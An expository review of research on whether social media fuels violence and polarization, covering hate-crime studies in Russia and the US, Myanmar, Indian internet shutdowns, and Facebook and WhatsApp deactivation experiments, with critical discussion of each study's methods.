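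In the United States, Müller and Schwarz studied the rise in anti-Muslim hate crime around Donald Trump's first presidential campaign. The FBI recorded roughly twice as many of these crimes per year in 2015–2017 as in 2010–2014. The increase was 32% larger in counties with one standard deviation more Twitter users. One standard deviation on the study's scale means nearly six times as many users, so 10% more users would mean an increase only about 1.5% larger. The Russian estimate for the most nationalist city is more than ten times as large, which is another reason to suspect it is too high.

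As in Russia, the effect depended on existing local conditions. Heavier Twitter use went with a larger rise only in counties that had at least one hate group on the Southern Poverty Law Center's list. Heavier use also made no difference before Trump's campaign began in June 2015, although people in these counties had been using Twitter for years. So the network alone was not enough to increase violence.

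Müller and Schwarz ran several checks on the instrument. Hate crime did not increase more in the home counties of people who follow other festivals, such as Coachella and Burning Man, and who joined Twitter in March 2007 or in the month of their own festival. The instrument also did not predict changes in property crimes such as car theft, where the victim's identity matters less.

The weakest assumption is that, without Twitter, recorded hate crime would have risen equally in the 155 counties that gained March joiners and in otherwise similar counties. One reason to doubt this is that the study adds one to each county's count before taking logarithms, because most counties report no anti-Muslim crimes. If such crimes doubled everywhere for reasons unrelated to Twitter, the measured rise would be ln(1.2 ÷ 1.1) = 0.09 in a county that went from 0.1 to 0.2 a year, and ln(11 ÷ 6) = 0.61 in a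 county that went from 5 to 10. Populous counties would appear to have larger increases, and most festival-goers presumably lived in those counties.

The study adjusts for population mainly by sorting counties into tenths, but counties in the top tenth range from about 200,000 people to ten million. The check with other festivals helps here, because their followers presumably also live mostly in populous counties.

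The same method also gives a 31% larger increase in hate crimes of all kinds. This result is harder to explain away because anti-Muslim crimes, at a few hundred a year out of several thousand, are too few to account for it. Either Twitter increased crimes against many groups, or the police in these counties began recording more hate crimes of every kind. A national survey of crime victims suggests that they became slightly less likely to report hate crimes to the police after 2015, but it can't show whether police recording changed in particular counties.

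### Riots and armed conflict

Hate crimes are mostly committed by one person or a few, whereas the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021 involved a large crowd of Trump's supporters trying to stop Congress from confirming his election defeat. In *Social Media vs. Democracy*, Müller, Schwarz and Shen (2026) again used differences in Twitter use that they consider close to chance. They found that greater exposure to Twitter predicted participation in the attack, donations to anti-democratic causes, belief that the election was fraudulent and support for the rioters.

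The participation result is the most relevant to violence and probably the easiest to bias. Researchers can count only participants who have been identified, and investigators identified many of them from social media posts. If Twitter users were easier to identify, places with more of them would seem to have sent more people to Washington even if they had not. The results on donations and beliefs do not have this problem, but they do not measure violence.

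Myanmar's army has fought ethnic armed groups for decades, and in 2017 it drove roughly 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. UN investigators and human rights groups have criticized Facebook's role in spreading hatred of the Rohingya. In *When Facebook is the internet*, Tähtinen (2021) studied whether access to Facebook had affected the conflict more generally. People in Myanmar mostly went online through Facebook, which makes it easier there than elsewhere to separate the effect of social media from that of the rest of the internet.

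Tähtinen combined a sudden change in Facebook's availability with local differences in mobile phone coverage. If Facebook affected conflict, the number of clashes should have changed more in places with coverage than in places without it.

The conclusions changed between versions. In the 2021 draft, Facebook availability reduced conflict on average, though it may have escalated conflict where ethnic tensions were particularly high. The version published in *World Development* in 2024 reports no general increase in conflict and only suggestive evidence of an increase tied to the Rohingya crisis.

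The weakest assumption concerns phone coverage. Companies put up masts where people live and where engineers can work safely, and violence in these places may have followed a different trend from violence in remote, contested hills. Coverage also helps soldiers and rebels communicate, and it helps witnesses report clashes. Better reporting would make Facebook look more harmful than it was, while placing masts in safer areas would make it look less harmful.

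An average over the whole country is also weak evidence about Facebook's role in the violence against the Rohingya. Most of that violence took place in one state over a short period, so for statistical purposes it is close to a single event. Facebook could have contributed to it without affecting most of Myanmar's other conflicts, and a comparison of places with and without coverage would have trouble detecting that contribution.

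### Persuasion or coordination

A social network could increase violence through persuasion, by making more people hostile enough to attack, or through coordination, by helping people who are already hostile find each other and act together. Bursztyn and colleagues built a mathematical model with both mechanisms.

In the model, a person's opinion of other ethnic groups depends on their previous opinion, the opinions of the people they meet, and random events. Offline, people meet a cross-section of their own city, which pulls them toward its average opinion. Online, they spend part of their time with people who already agree with them, so the pull is weaker and opinions spread out. In the long run, the variance of opinion in a city is

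variance = s² ÷ (1 − a²), where a = w + (1 − w) × t × h

Here s² is the variance of the random events, w is the weight people give to their own previous opinion, t is the share of their interactions that take place online, and h is the share of their online time they spend with like-minded people.

Suppose w is 0.9 and h is 0.5, and t rises from 0 to 0.4 when a network arrives. Then a rises from 0.90 to 0.92, and the variance rises from 5.3s² to 6.5s². The average opinion does not change, but this modest increase in spread makes the extreme group more than half as large again. The share of people whose hostility is more than two of the original standard deviations above average rises from 2.3% to 3.6%.

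This may also resolve an apparent contradiction in the American results. Bursztyn and colleagues cite a finding by Fujiwara and colleagues that Twitter lowered the Republican share of the vote in 2016, yet the same platform could send more people to a riot in support of a Republican president. Both are possible because a network can move average opinion one way while enlarging the extreme at the other end.

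Researchers have compared attacks by groups with attacks by individuals to separate the effects of coordination from those of persuasion. In the most nationalist Russian city, a 10% increase in VK users raised hate crimes with several perpetrators by 19.7% and those with one by 13.2%. Bursztyn and colleagues take this as a sign that coordination mattered along with persuasion. But both estimates are imprecise, and their 95% intervals overlap almost completely.

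Persuasion alone could produce the same pattern. A group attack needs at least two willing people to meet. In the example above, the share of willing people grows by a factor of nearly 1.6, and attacks by individuals would grow by the same factor. The chance that two people who meet at random are both willing grows by a factor of about 2.5 (1.6 × 1.6). People would have fewer random meetings because they spend time with like-minded people online, but group attacks from random meetings would still double. So a larger effect on group attacks doesn't show that anyone used VK to organize them.

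The American data show the opposite pattern: the whole effect of Twitter comes from crimes with a single perpetrator. Müller and Schwarz conclude that coordination is probably not the mechanism there. Since the typical hate crime in the FBI data has one perpetrator, there may also have been too few group attacks to detect an effect on them. In Germany, the law against online hate speech had more effect on attacks by several people than on attacks by one. Differences between the platforms may explain some of the difference in results, since VK and Facebook have groups where local people can get to know each other, while people mostly post publicly on Twitter.

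A survey gives more direct evidence of persuasion. In 2018, Bursztyn and colleagues questioned 4,447 people in 124 Russian cities with a method that hides whether any one person holds an unpopular opinion. Half of the sample saw four harmless statements and reported only how many they agreed with. The other half saw the same four plus a fifth, "I feel annoyance or dislike toward some ethnicities." The second group agreed with 0.38 more statements on average, which implies that about 38% of people agreed with the fifth one. When asked directly, 33% admitted the same feeling.

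The researchers estimate that 10% more VK users raised the hidden figure by 9.5 percentage points. The direction is plausible, but the effect is too large to be believable, because at that rate doubling the number of VK users would raise the figure by about 66 points, from 38% to more than 100%. The median city had only 39 respondents, split between the two lists, and the 95% interval runs from just below zero to about 20 points. The survey is therefore some evidence that VK made people more hostile, but it gives no usable estimate of how much.

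More VK use did not make people more willing to admit their hostility. If anything, fewer people admitted it when asked directly. This counts against another common theory, that social media increases violence by making hatred seem socially acceptable. It also means that a study of what people say in public could miss a change in what they think.

The aftermath of January 6 is a similar case. After the attack and Twitter's deletion of Trump's account, his supporters posted less toxic political content and fewer claims of a stolen election. Müller and colleagues found little change in the supporters' private beliefs about the election result or in their donations. If Twitter had helped to create those beliefs, its effect would have persisted after Trump's account was removed.

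Neither mechanism fits the timing of the American hate crimes very well. Slow persuasion should have had some effect before 2015, and people could have coordinated before Trump ran for president. Particular messages may instead have set off people who were already hostile, and Müller and Schwarz tested this with Trump's tweets. Anti-Muslim hate crimes rose in the days after he tweeted about Muslims, especially in counties with many Twitter users. But the tweets and the crimes could both have been reactions to the same news.

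Müller and Schwarz therefore used Trump's golf outings as an instrument. In 2017 he played on about 92 days and tweeted about as often on those days as on others, but 15 of his 34 negative tweets about Muslims fell on them. The estimated effect on hate crime is 18 times the estimate from the ordinary correlation. A gap that large is more likely to come from a noisy estimate, or from other differences between golf days and the rest, than from a true effect of that size. They call the analysis suggestive. Cable news also mentioned Muslims more after these tweets, so some attackers may have heard the message on television.

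The Capitol attack seems to have involved both a trigger and coordination. In December 2020 Trump used Twitter to call his supporters to Washington for January 6. The tweet gave a date and a place to the Proud Boys, a far-right group known for street fighting, who were already willing to act. The group then reorganized under a stricter chain of command and told members not to wear their usual colours.

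### Whether the feeds were ranked

None of these four studies compares a ranked feed with an unranked one, but in two of them ranking was absent for some or all of the period studied.

| Study | Period of the violence | Feed at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Bursztyn and colleagues, Russia | 2007–2015 | Probably chronological |
| Müller and Schwarz, United States | June 2015–2017 | Mostly chronological until 2016, then ranked |
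| Müller and colleagues, United States | January 2021 | Ranked by default |
| Tähtinen, Myanmar | After Facebook became widely available | Ranked |

VK appears to have introduced its ranked feed only in 2016, after the Russian crime data end. If so, any effect VK had on hate crime in nationalist cities came from connecting people through friends' posts, groups and messages. Ranking could have affected the survey of attitudes, however, because by 2018 the respondents could have been seeing ranked posts for two years.

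Twitter's change came in the middle of the period that Müller and Schwarz studied. The gap in anti-Muslim hate crime between counties with high and low Twitter use had already opened in 2015, when the feed was still mostly chronological, so ranking can hardly have caused that part of the effect. Ranking might have added to the effect in 2016 and 2017, but the presidential election fell in the same period, and the county data can't separate the two.

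Ranking could have contributed to the violence in Myanmar and at the Capitol from the start. Facebook's software may have moved posts attacking the Rohingya higher in people's feeds, and Twitter's may have done the same for claims of a stolen election. Researchers can't tell from differences in phone coverage or in early adoption of Twitter whether ranking led to violence in either case.

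## Internet shutdowns and violence

Governments can shut off a whole region's internet access, including ranked social media feeds, within hours. Indian authorities imposed at least 646 shutdowns between 2018 and 2023, the most of any country, according to *Free Discontinuity Regression* (2023). They mainly wanted to stop protests, communal violence (violence between religious groups) and cheating in exams. In 2022 fewer than 4% of Indian internet subscribers had a wired connection, so suspending mobile data cuts off almost everyone.

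If the internet fuels violence from day to day, violence should be lower during shutdowns. Studies from India conflict on whether it is, partly because officials choose when and where to cut the connection.

### Why an order is weaker evidence than an accident

Governments often shut down the internet in response to violence they see or expect, whereas the faults that took German towns offline were accidental. In March 2021, for example, communal clashes broke out in Bhainsa, a town in the Indian state of Telangana, and the authorities suspended mobile internet the next day to stop inflammatory rumours, according to the Internet Society's *Internet suspended in Telangana, India, 7 March 2021*.

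The timing of a shutdown can bias a study in either direction. Suppose a town usually has one violent incident a day. One Monday it has five, and officials cut the internet that night. If there are three incidents on Tuesday and one on Wednesday, the shutdown seems to have worked, but the numbers could look the same if the riot was already ending.

Suppose officials shut down the internet in ten towns. Eight have one incident on the first day and none afterwards, so officials restore their access by the second day. The other two have three incidents every day and stay offline. The average among offline towns rises from (8 × 1 + 2 × 3) ÷ 10 = 1.4 incidents on the first day to 3 on the second. Violence seems to more than double during a shutdown, although it did not increase in any town.

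Officials may also cut the internet before using force. *Strategic disruptions* (Miner, 2025) found that Indian shutdowns mostly occur in areas with less support for the ruling party, after violence by the opposition and before the military escalates its violence. Deutsche Welle's *India's internet shutdowns are like 'invisibility cloaks'* reports that almost half of the shutdowns occurred amid state violence, such as gunfights in Kashmir or deaths in police custody. So if violence rises after a shutdown, the cause may be an operation that the government was already planning.

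Shutdowns also tend to come with other measures. In Bhainsa, the authorities invoked a section of the criminal code that lets them ban gatherings. A study of the town could not determine whether calm returned because of the ban, the police or the loss of the internet.

Shutdowns also cut people off from information that might prevent violence. The Bhainsa shutdown made it harder for residents to get emergency information and contact their families. After bombings killed more than 250 people in Sri Lanka in April 2019, the government blocked Facebook, WhatsApp and other services, saying it wanted to stop false reports. Meanwhile, Sri Lankan media circulated police reports that wrongly identified an American university student as a terrorist, as Rydzak (2019) recounts in *Shutting down social media does not reduce violence, but rather fuels it*.

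Finally, a shutdown makes violence harder to count. Good Authority's *In dozens of countries, governments rely on internet shutdowns to hide repression* describes a crackdown after which many people did not post their photos and videos even when they were back online, and some deleted them for fear of arrest. Missing reports make a shutdown look more peaceful than it was, so they could explain a finding that shutdowns reduce violence, but not a finding that shutdowns increase it.

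### Two studies of Indian riots

Rydzak combined daily data on thousands of protests in India's 36 states and territories in 2016 with the place, timing and length of each shutdown. During a shutdown, each successive day of protest was more violent than it typically would have been with the internet on. Shutdowns had inconsistent effects on peaceful demonstrations.

Rydzak argues that a peaceful march takes more coordination than a riot, so people who can no longer agree on a time, a route and a set of rules may turn to tactics that need less planning. The evidence for this explanation is mixed. If coordination were the main factor, a blackout should affect organized protests differently from leaderless ones, but his paper *Of Blackouts and Bandhs* (2019) reports only weak effects on both. It also finds that non-violent action increased when state violence coincided with a shutdown.

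Michael Collyer and Joss Wright used data from 2016 to 2019 and reached a different result, which the Global Information and Technology Controls Hub summarized in *A Bayesian Analysis of Collective Action and Internet Shutdowns in India* (2022). They first tested whether unrest predicts shutdowns. Across India, a shutdown was more likely on days with more riots. The coefficient was 0.09, with a 95% credible interval of 0.04 to 0.15 (the range that contains the true value with 95% probability, given the model). In Jammu and Kashmir, the region with the most shutdowns, the coefficient was 0.15 for riots and 0.07 for protests. This is direct evidence of the problem with ordered shutdowns, because shutdown days were already unusual.

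Collyer and Wright also found that, across India, the number of riots fell by 0.08 with each further day of a shutdown. If their model uses a logarithmic scale, as models of counts usually do, this means about 8% fewer riots per additional day. The number of protests did not clearly change, and neither did the number of riots in Jammu and Kashmir. Collyer and Wright call the drop in riots marginal and acknowledge that other factors could be confounding it.

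The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Collyer and Wright compared later days of a shutdown with earlier ones, while Rydzak compared protests under a shutdown with protests where the internet stayed on. Both results would be correct if riots faded during a shutdown, but more slowly than they would have with the internet on.

Both results could also arise if shutdowns had no effect. A riot that dies down on its own would produce the decline that Collyer and Wright found. Rydzak's result would follow if officials mostly cut the internet during protests that were going to turn violent anyway. His finding is therefore weak evidence that shutdowns cause violence. It still weakens the case of governments that defend shutdowns as a way to keep the peace, because he found no consistent link between blackouts and lower levels of protest over several days.

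### Hashtags and attacks on minorities

Researchers can avoid this problem by excluding shutdowns that officials ordered because of unrest. Schutte, Karell and Barrett (2025) did this in *Online speech and communal conflict*, a study of Koo, an Indian network similar to Twitter that was popular with Hindu nationalists until it closed in 2024.

The study analyzed 22.4 million posts and tracked two groups of hashtags. The first was based on "Jai Shri Ram" (Glory to Lord Ram). Many Hindus use it as a peaceful expression of faith, but it became a nationalist slogan after Hindu activists demolished a 16th-century mosque in 1992. Attackers have also used it as a battle cry. The second group referred to Kabir, a 15th-century saint associated with harmony between Hindus and Muslims.

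For each day from September 2020 to February 2022, the researchers calculated each group's share of all Hindi-language activity on Koo and compared that share with the number of attacks on Muslims and Christians in ten Hindi-speaking states the next day. As in the German study, the regression included a separate baseline for each state and for each week.

Attacks were more common after days with a larger share of "Jai Shri Ram" hashtags (a coefficient of 0.163) and less common after days with a larger share of Kabir hashtags (−0.489). There were 99 attacks in 5,310 state-days, or about 0.019 per state-day. If the shares enter the regression as plain fractions, a one-percentage-point increase in the "Jai Shri Ram" share predicts 0.0016 more attacks per state the next day, about 9% of the average, and the same increase in the Kabir share predicts about 26% fewer. The Kabir result was no longer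 statistically significant when the researchers extended the period to December 2022, for which their data on posts were incomplete.

The study is less precise than its 22.4 million posts suggest, because its estimates depend on just 99 attacks, some of which were harassment or property damage. Koo did not reveal where its users were, so the study uses the same hashtag shares for all ten states on a given day. In effect, it compares 531 days with one another, mostly days within the same week.

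A religious festival, a court ruling or a politician's speech could increase both use of the slogan and attacks over a day or two, and the weekly baseline would not remove such a short effect. Schutte and colleagues tested their interpretation and found that attacks did not predict hashtags, and that hashtags about cricket did not predict attacks. The link also appeared only after February 2021, when India's ruling party endorsed Koo and many of its supporters joined. These tests make a coincidence less likely, but a rise in religious tension would also fit the first two results, because it could show up online before it led to attacks and has nothing to do with cricket.

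Much as the German study did, the researchers used internet outages to test whether the link between hashtags and attacks weakened where people couldn't get online. They excluded shutdowns that officials had justified by public safety, precaution or incendiary content. In the remaining data, attacks did not predict outages, which supports the comparison. The link was present when a state had no outages and disappeared as outages affected more of its districts.

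This result deserves little weight for three reasons. First, there were few attacks. If one state-day in twenty had an outage, only about five of the 99 attacks would fall on those days, which would make a link hard to detect even if it were still there.

The second is that most of the state usually stays online. If the theory is right, an outage in one district should hardly affect a link measured across a state such as Uttar Pradesh, which has more than 240 million people. Yet the researchers got similar results when they counted a state as having an outage if any of its districts had one.

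It is also unclear how much the outages reduced the use of Koo. The study estimates that they lowered activity by 129 impressions (posts, likes and shares), with a standard error of 1,592. The researchers call this "some evidence" of a decrease and point out that they could measure Koo activity only for the whole country. But the standard error is twelve times the estimate, so the result is no evidence that the outages reduced Koo use, which the test depends on.

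The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), where Schutte works, said in a press release that the absence of internet access "effectively halted this cycle" of hateful posts and violence. But the paper claims only that its results are consistent with an effect of the posts, and it states that observational studies cannot prove causation. It also finds that most "Jai Shri Ram" posts had a positive tone and were not hate speech. If such posts do contribute to attacks, a platform that removed or demoted only hate speech would miss them.

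### Myanmar's nationwide shutdown

Myanmar's army seized power in 2021, and opponents used Facebook to announce protests and document abuses. Six weeks after the coup, the regime ordered telephone companies to block all mobile data. Fertig's *Technology of liberation or control?* describes a study of what followed, which Fertig (2026) lists as a working paper with Megan Ryan.

Indian officials pick out individual towns for their unrest, but the Myanmar army's order covered the whole country. The shutdown still had more effect in places where more people had mobile internet. Fertig and Ryan modelled how radio signals travel over Myanmar's terrain to estimate how many people in each township had reliable mobile internet. They then compared changes in better- and worse-connected townships, using records of protests and violence and more than 17 million Facebook posts.

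The shutdown clearly reduced Facebook use. The number of posts per day fell by more than half, with an additional drop of 2–3% for every 10,000 more people with mobile internet in a township. Protests fell by about 25% nationally, with an additional drop of 8–9% for every 10,000 more people connected. The study found no corresponding effect on violent events.

The fall in protests might have another cause. Well-connected townships are presumably more urban, and if the army cracked down harder on cities in the same weeks, protests there would have fallen faster even with the internet on. Missing reports are a less likely explanation, because they should also have reduced the count of violent events, which did not fall. They could still explain the fall in protests if a real increase in violence offset the missing reports of violent events.

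The result for violence is also hard to interpret because it combines armed clashes with attacks on civilians. The army might have attacked fewer civilians because there were fewer protests to break up, while its opponents might have turned to weapons because they could no longer organize marches. These changes could cancel out in the total. Fertig's account does not give separate results for the two sides, so we can't tell whether this happened.

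Evidence from Myanmar partly supports Rydzak's theory. Peaceful protest did seem to depend on the internet, but the overall figures show no sign that protesters switched to violence.

The effect on protests did not last. During later shutdowns, Facebook activity again fell more in well-connected areas, but protests no longer fell more there. Fertig attributes this to the army's growing control of the internet. By then the army was arresting people for their posts, its supporters were flooding Facebook with propaganda and threats, and a smaller share of posts was about politics. So the effect of a shutdown depends on what people were doing online before it, and an estimate from one month may not hold a few months later, even in the same country.

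Innovations for Poverty Action's *Technology of Liberation or Control?* found that, in the long run, places in Myanmar with more internet access had more political violence and more military control. This evidence is weaker than the comparison around the shutdown because it has the same problem with phone mast placement as the study of Facebook's earlier spread in Myanmar. The military may also keep networks running in the areas it controls.

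### Ranking and the rest of the internet

Even a randomly timed shutdown would measure the effect of the whole internet, not of ranking alone. Suppose ranked feeds cause four attacks a week in a region, while online warnings and corrections prevent three. A shutdown would then reduce attacks by only one a week. If the warnings and corrections prevented five, a shutdown would increase attacks by one a week, even though switching off only the ranking would have prevented four.

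If violence falls during a shutdown, the loss of ranked feeds is only one possible reason. A shutdown also stops rumours from spreading through messaging apps such as WhatsApp, which show messages in the order they arrive. Ranking could still have contributed to violence that continues during a shutdown, because a week offline, like the short outages in Germany, would not undo years of persuasion.

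Exam shutdowns are a better test than most because the exam timetable sets their dates. They could show whether a few hours offline changes the number of attacks, though a study would need to cover many places to include enough attacks. To isolate the effect of ranking, a government would have to leave the internet on and have platforms show posts chronologically in some districts but not others, at times unrelated to unrest. None of the shutdowns in these studies worked that way.

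## Experiments that pay people to leave a platform

In a deactivation experiment, researchers pay a randomly chosen group of people to stop using one platform. This avoids the main weakness of the shutdown studies, because no official chooses the dates or the people in response to unrest. Researchers can also ask each participant about opponents, elections and other ethnic groups.

Leaving Facebook slightly reduced disagreement over policy in one American trial and changed very little in a larger one. In Bosnia and Herzegovina, people who left thought worse of other ethnic groups than people who stayed.

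### How the design works

*The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest trial. Meta first recruited participants by placing invitations in the feeds of 10.6 million Facebook users and 2.6 million Instagram users.

Next, researchers have to learn what payment people would accept. This trial asked everyone who clicked on the invitation whether they would deactivate their account for one week for $25, and for six weeks for $150. To find an exact price, researchers can ask for the smallest payment a person would accept, then draw an offer at random and make the deal only if the offer is at least that high. People have no reason to exaggerate, because someone who would quit for $80 but asks for $120 would miss a $100 offer.

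The researchers then randomly assigned 27% of the participants to the six-week offer and the rest to the one-week offer. Giving both groups a week off made their experiences more alike, so that fewer people would drop out when they learned their assignment. The comparison therefore covers the five weeks when only the first group was offered payment to stay away.

Researchers also need to check that people leave. Before the trial, about 90% of participants used their platform on a given day. During the five weeks, 15–20% of the group with the six-week offer did, according to Meta's records. The researchers scaled up the differences between the groups to estimate the effect of staying away completely.

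Payment and compliance checks matter because people find it hard to cut back on social media. *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?* (Dolan, 2026) describes four experiments with more than 870 people, some of whom were told to limit their use to 30 or 60 minutes a day. The vast majority of those given a limit exceeded it. The experiments measured mental health, not political attitudes.

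At the end, both groups answer the same survey. The 2020 trial also used state voting records and public campaign donation records, which do not depend on what people say about themselves.

The experiment measured how a few weeks away from the platform affected people who would accept the payment, and they are a small minority. Of the 10.6 million Facebook users invited, 673,388 clicked and 52,821 agreed to take part and were willing to deactivate. The final sample was 19,857, or about one in 530 of those invited. The researchers weighted it to match American Facebook users in race, party, education and activity, but weighting can't correct for traits that nobody measured. Someone who organizes a militia through a Facebook group, for example, would probably not deactivate for $150.

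### Two American elections

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Their advertisements reached 1.9 million users, and 2,897 of them completed the opening survey and entered the trial. Those who left Facebook spent less time online, watched more television alone, and saw more of their friends and family. They also knew less about the news.

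Leaving Facebook reduced issue polarization, the gap between people's opinions on policy, by 0.10 s.d., about the distance from the 50th to the 54th percentile. Affective polarization, which concerns how people feel about the other side, fell by 0.06 s.d., which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The 2020 trial did not reproduce the result for issue polarization, although it was much larger.

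| Trial | Change in affective polarization (s.d.) | Change in issue polarization (s.d.) |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | −0.06, not significant | −0.10, significant |
| Facebook, 2020 | −0.031, not significant | Not significant; between −0.04 and 0.04 |
| Instagram, 2020 | −0.030, not significant | Not significant; between −0.04 and 0.04 |

Gentzkow suggests that the type of election explains the difference (*Facebook went away. Political divides didn't budge*, published by SIEPR, the Stanford economics institute where he is a senior fellow). In a presidential race, people hear about politics everywhere, so one platform adds little, while in a midterm more of what they hear may come from Facebook. The two trials also asked about different issues, and the 2018 estimate could be too high by chance because it comes from a smaller sample. Two elections are too few to tell which explanation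 is right.

Both parties can also shift in the same direction without changing the distance between them. If Republicans move from 5 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale and Democrats from 3 to 2.8, the distance is still 2. Something like this may have happened in 2020, when leaving Facebook increased issue polarization among strong Democrats and seemed to decrease it among strong Republicans, as it would if both had moved toward Democratic positions.

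The 2020 Facebook estimate for affective polarization was borderline. Its P-value was 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, but the trial tested eight main outcomes on each of two platforms. With 16 tests, about one would be expected to pass that threshold by chance even if leaving had no effect on anything. The researchers had therefore committed in advance to a stricter test, which adjusts for the number of outcomes and requires a Q-value below 0.05. The estimate's Q-value was 0.189, well above that limit.

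Allcott and colleagues describe the 2020 estimates as small relative to the long-term trend. They cite research showing that affective polarization in the United States has grown by an average of 0.021 s.d. a year since 1978. At that rate, a reduction of 0.031 s.d. in five weeks would undo about a year and a half of growth. If real, that effect would be small compared with four decades of growth but not negligible.

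In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2026), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues used the same trials to estimate effects on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety. The index improved by 0.060 standard deviations among people who left Facebook and by 0.041 among those who left Instagram. Since the trials could detect effects this small, the weak political results are not explained by small samples or unresponsive participants.

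### Votes for Trump and trust in the election

People who left Facebook in 2020 were also less likely to say they had voted for Donald Trump. The trial scored a vote for Trump as 1, a vote for Joe Biden as −1 and anything else as 0. Leaving Facebook lowered the average score by 0.026, equivalent to 13 in every 1,000 participants switching from Trump to Biden. Within the sample, Trump's share of the two-party vote fell by 1.16 percentage points.

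An effect of that size could decide a close election, but its Q-value of 0.076 missed the limit of 0.05 that the researchers had set in advance. Attitudes to Trump also changed less than would be expected if so many votes had moved. Based on the link between favourable views of Trump and votes for him in the control group, the small drop in his favourability would lower the vote score by only 0.008. But the result held up when the researchers made the worst-case assumption about who had failed to complete the final survey.

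If the effect is real, Facebook helped Trump in 2020, whereas Fujiwara and colleagues found that Twitter had hurt him in 2016. The two platforms could have had opposite effects because they had different users and carried different messages. We can't tell from the trial what on Facebook would have helped him. Trump's campaign may have used the site better than Biden's, or users' own posts may have favoured him.

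Leaving either platform had almost no effect on an index of trust in the election, which included a question about fraud, though trust appears to have risen among heavier users who left Facebook. The overall result does not necessarily conflict with research linking Twitter to belief in a stolen election and to the attack on the Capitol, because the trial covered different platforms and an earlier period. Meta restored the accounts on November 4, the day after the election, so the trial missed the two months of posts about a stolen election that preceded the January 6 attack.

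Meta paid for the study, and some of its employees worked on it. The academic leaders had the final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block publication. But Meta also ran a deactivation study on its own, which it never published.

### A week off Facebook in Bosnia and Herzegovina

Ethnic hostility is closer than American partisan dislike to the violence in Germany, Russia and Myanmar. Asimovic, Nagler and colleagues (2021), in *Testing the effects of Facebook usage in an ethnically polarized setting*, studied it in Bosnia and Herzegovina, where Bosniaks, Serbs and Croats fought a war in the 1990s. They chose the week of July 7–14, 2019, because it included the annual commemoration of the Srebrenica genocide, when people argue about the war more than usual.

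The researchers recruited people through Facebook advertisements, selected those who followed news or political pages, and randomly assigned 556 of them to leave Facebook or stay. A program checked twice a day whether those who had agreed to leave still had active profiles. In the end, 159 people who left and 194 who stayed completed the survey.

Leaving the platform lowered participants' regard for other ethnic groups by 0.24 s.d. on an index, although the researchers had predicted an improvement. The index combined warmth toward other groups, willingness to cooperate with them, social distance, ratings of their character, and beliefs about how they saw the participant's own group. Warmth clearly fell. Willingness to cooperate also seemed to fall, by 0.21 s.d., but this estimate is less certain. Ratings of character hardly changed.

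The proposed explanation is that Facebook gave people contact with other groups that they did not have offline. The researchers used census data to divide the participants' towns into a more ethnically mixed half and a less mixed half. Leaving Facebook had a strong negative effect on attitudes in the less mixed towns and no effect in the more mixed ones.

One plausible explanation is that a Serb in a town where nearly everyone is Serb may meet few Bosniaks except online. Facebook shows people posts by their acquaintances and their acquaintances' friends, and all three groups can read one another's posts without translation. Someone who leaves Facebook in a mixed town still meets people from other groups at work and in the shops. People who left also reported spending more time with friends and family, in a week when many families were probably talking about the war.

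Another possibility is that people who left Facebook missed messages of reconciliation there that week. But the researchers found that most articles on the Facebook pages of leading news outlets emphasized the divisions between groups, so the news probably did not improve the attitudes of people who stayed.

There are good reasons to be cautious about this account. The researchers thought of comparing towns only after seeing the main result, and the comparison splits an already small sample in half. They also collected 134 participants' Facebook friend lists and estimated how ethnically mixed each list was. The results were in the expected direction but too imprecise to support a conclusion.

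Uneven dropout is a more basic concern. After learning their assignment, 35% of the people asked to leave Facebook did not confirm in time that they would take part, compared with 25% of those asked to stay. People with friends in other ethnic groups may have been especially reluctant to give up Facebook. If so, the people who remained in the study after being asked to leave Facebook would have had colder attitudes toward other groups even if leaving had no effect. To produce the full 0.24 s.d. difference, the extra dropouts would need to have been about 1.5 s.d. warmer toward other groups than average. That seems unlikely, but a smaller bias could still matter because the 95% interval, about −0.45 to −0.03, nearly includes zero.

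In *Replicating the Effects of Facebook Deactivation in an Ethnically Polarized Setting*, Asimovic, Nagler and Tucker (2023) repeated the trial in Cyprus and found no significant effect on attitudes to other ethnic groups, which weakened the case further. The link with offline contact reappeared only among people who took part in 2021. The Bosnian estimate may have been too large, as significant results from small trials often are. Or Facebook may provide less contact between the two main communities in Cyprus, which speak Greek and Turkish.

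These two trials are evidence against the assumption that leaving Facebook would improve ethnic relations within a week, but they do not show that Facebook generally improves them. Asimovic and colleagues point out that people with the most extreme views probably did not take part, because those who use Facebook to spread hatred would have little interest in a study run by an American university.

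### WhatsApp and other recent trials

Newer trials cover more countries and include WhatsApp. *Reducing Social Media Usage During Elections* (Majumdar, Ventura and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment run before 2024 elections in Brazil, India and South Africa, with a final sample of 2,220 people. Few people could do without WhatsApp altogether, so the researchers paid some participants to use it for no more than ten minutes a day and others to avoid photos, videos and other media on it. Both groups kept to their limits for four weeks, while a control group changed its behaviour for only three days.

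Both changes meant that people saw fewer false stories and uncivil political arguments, but also less real news. Their feelings toward supporters of the main parties and toward ethnic or religious groups did not shift, and neither did their opinions on policy. *Misinformation Exposure Beyond Traditional Feeds* (2025) reports a similar result from Brazil's 2022 presidential election, when people who reduced their WhatsApp activity saw fewer false rumours, with limited effects on their beliefs or polarization.

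These results show that people can see substantially less hostile or false content without any measurable change in how they feel about each other, at least over a few weeks. Studies that measure only exposure may therefore mislead readers about polarization.

The WhatsApp trials are also a rough check on the role of ranking, because WhatsApp has no ranked feed. If ranking were a powerful short-term cause of polarization, leaving Facebook should reduce polarization more than cutting back on WhatsApp does. The 2020 trial provides little evidence that it does. But the comparison is loose, because the trials took place in different countries and the WhatsApp users only cut back, while the Facebook users left.

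Majumdar and colleagues list a French trial, published in 2024 as *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, among the studies that changed what people read or watched but not their political attitudes. So the recent trials mostly extend the near-zero results of 2020 to other countries and to private messaging.

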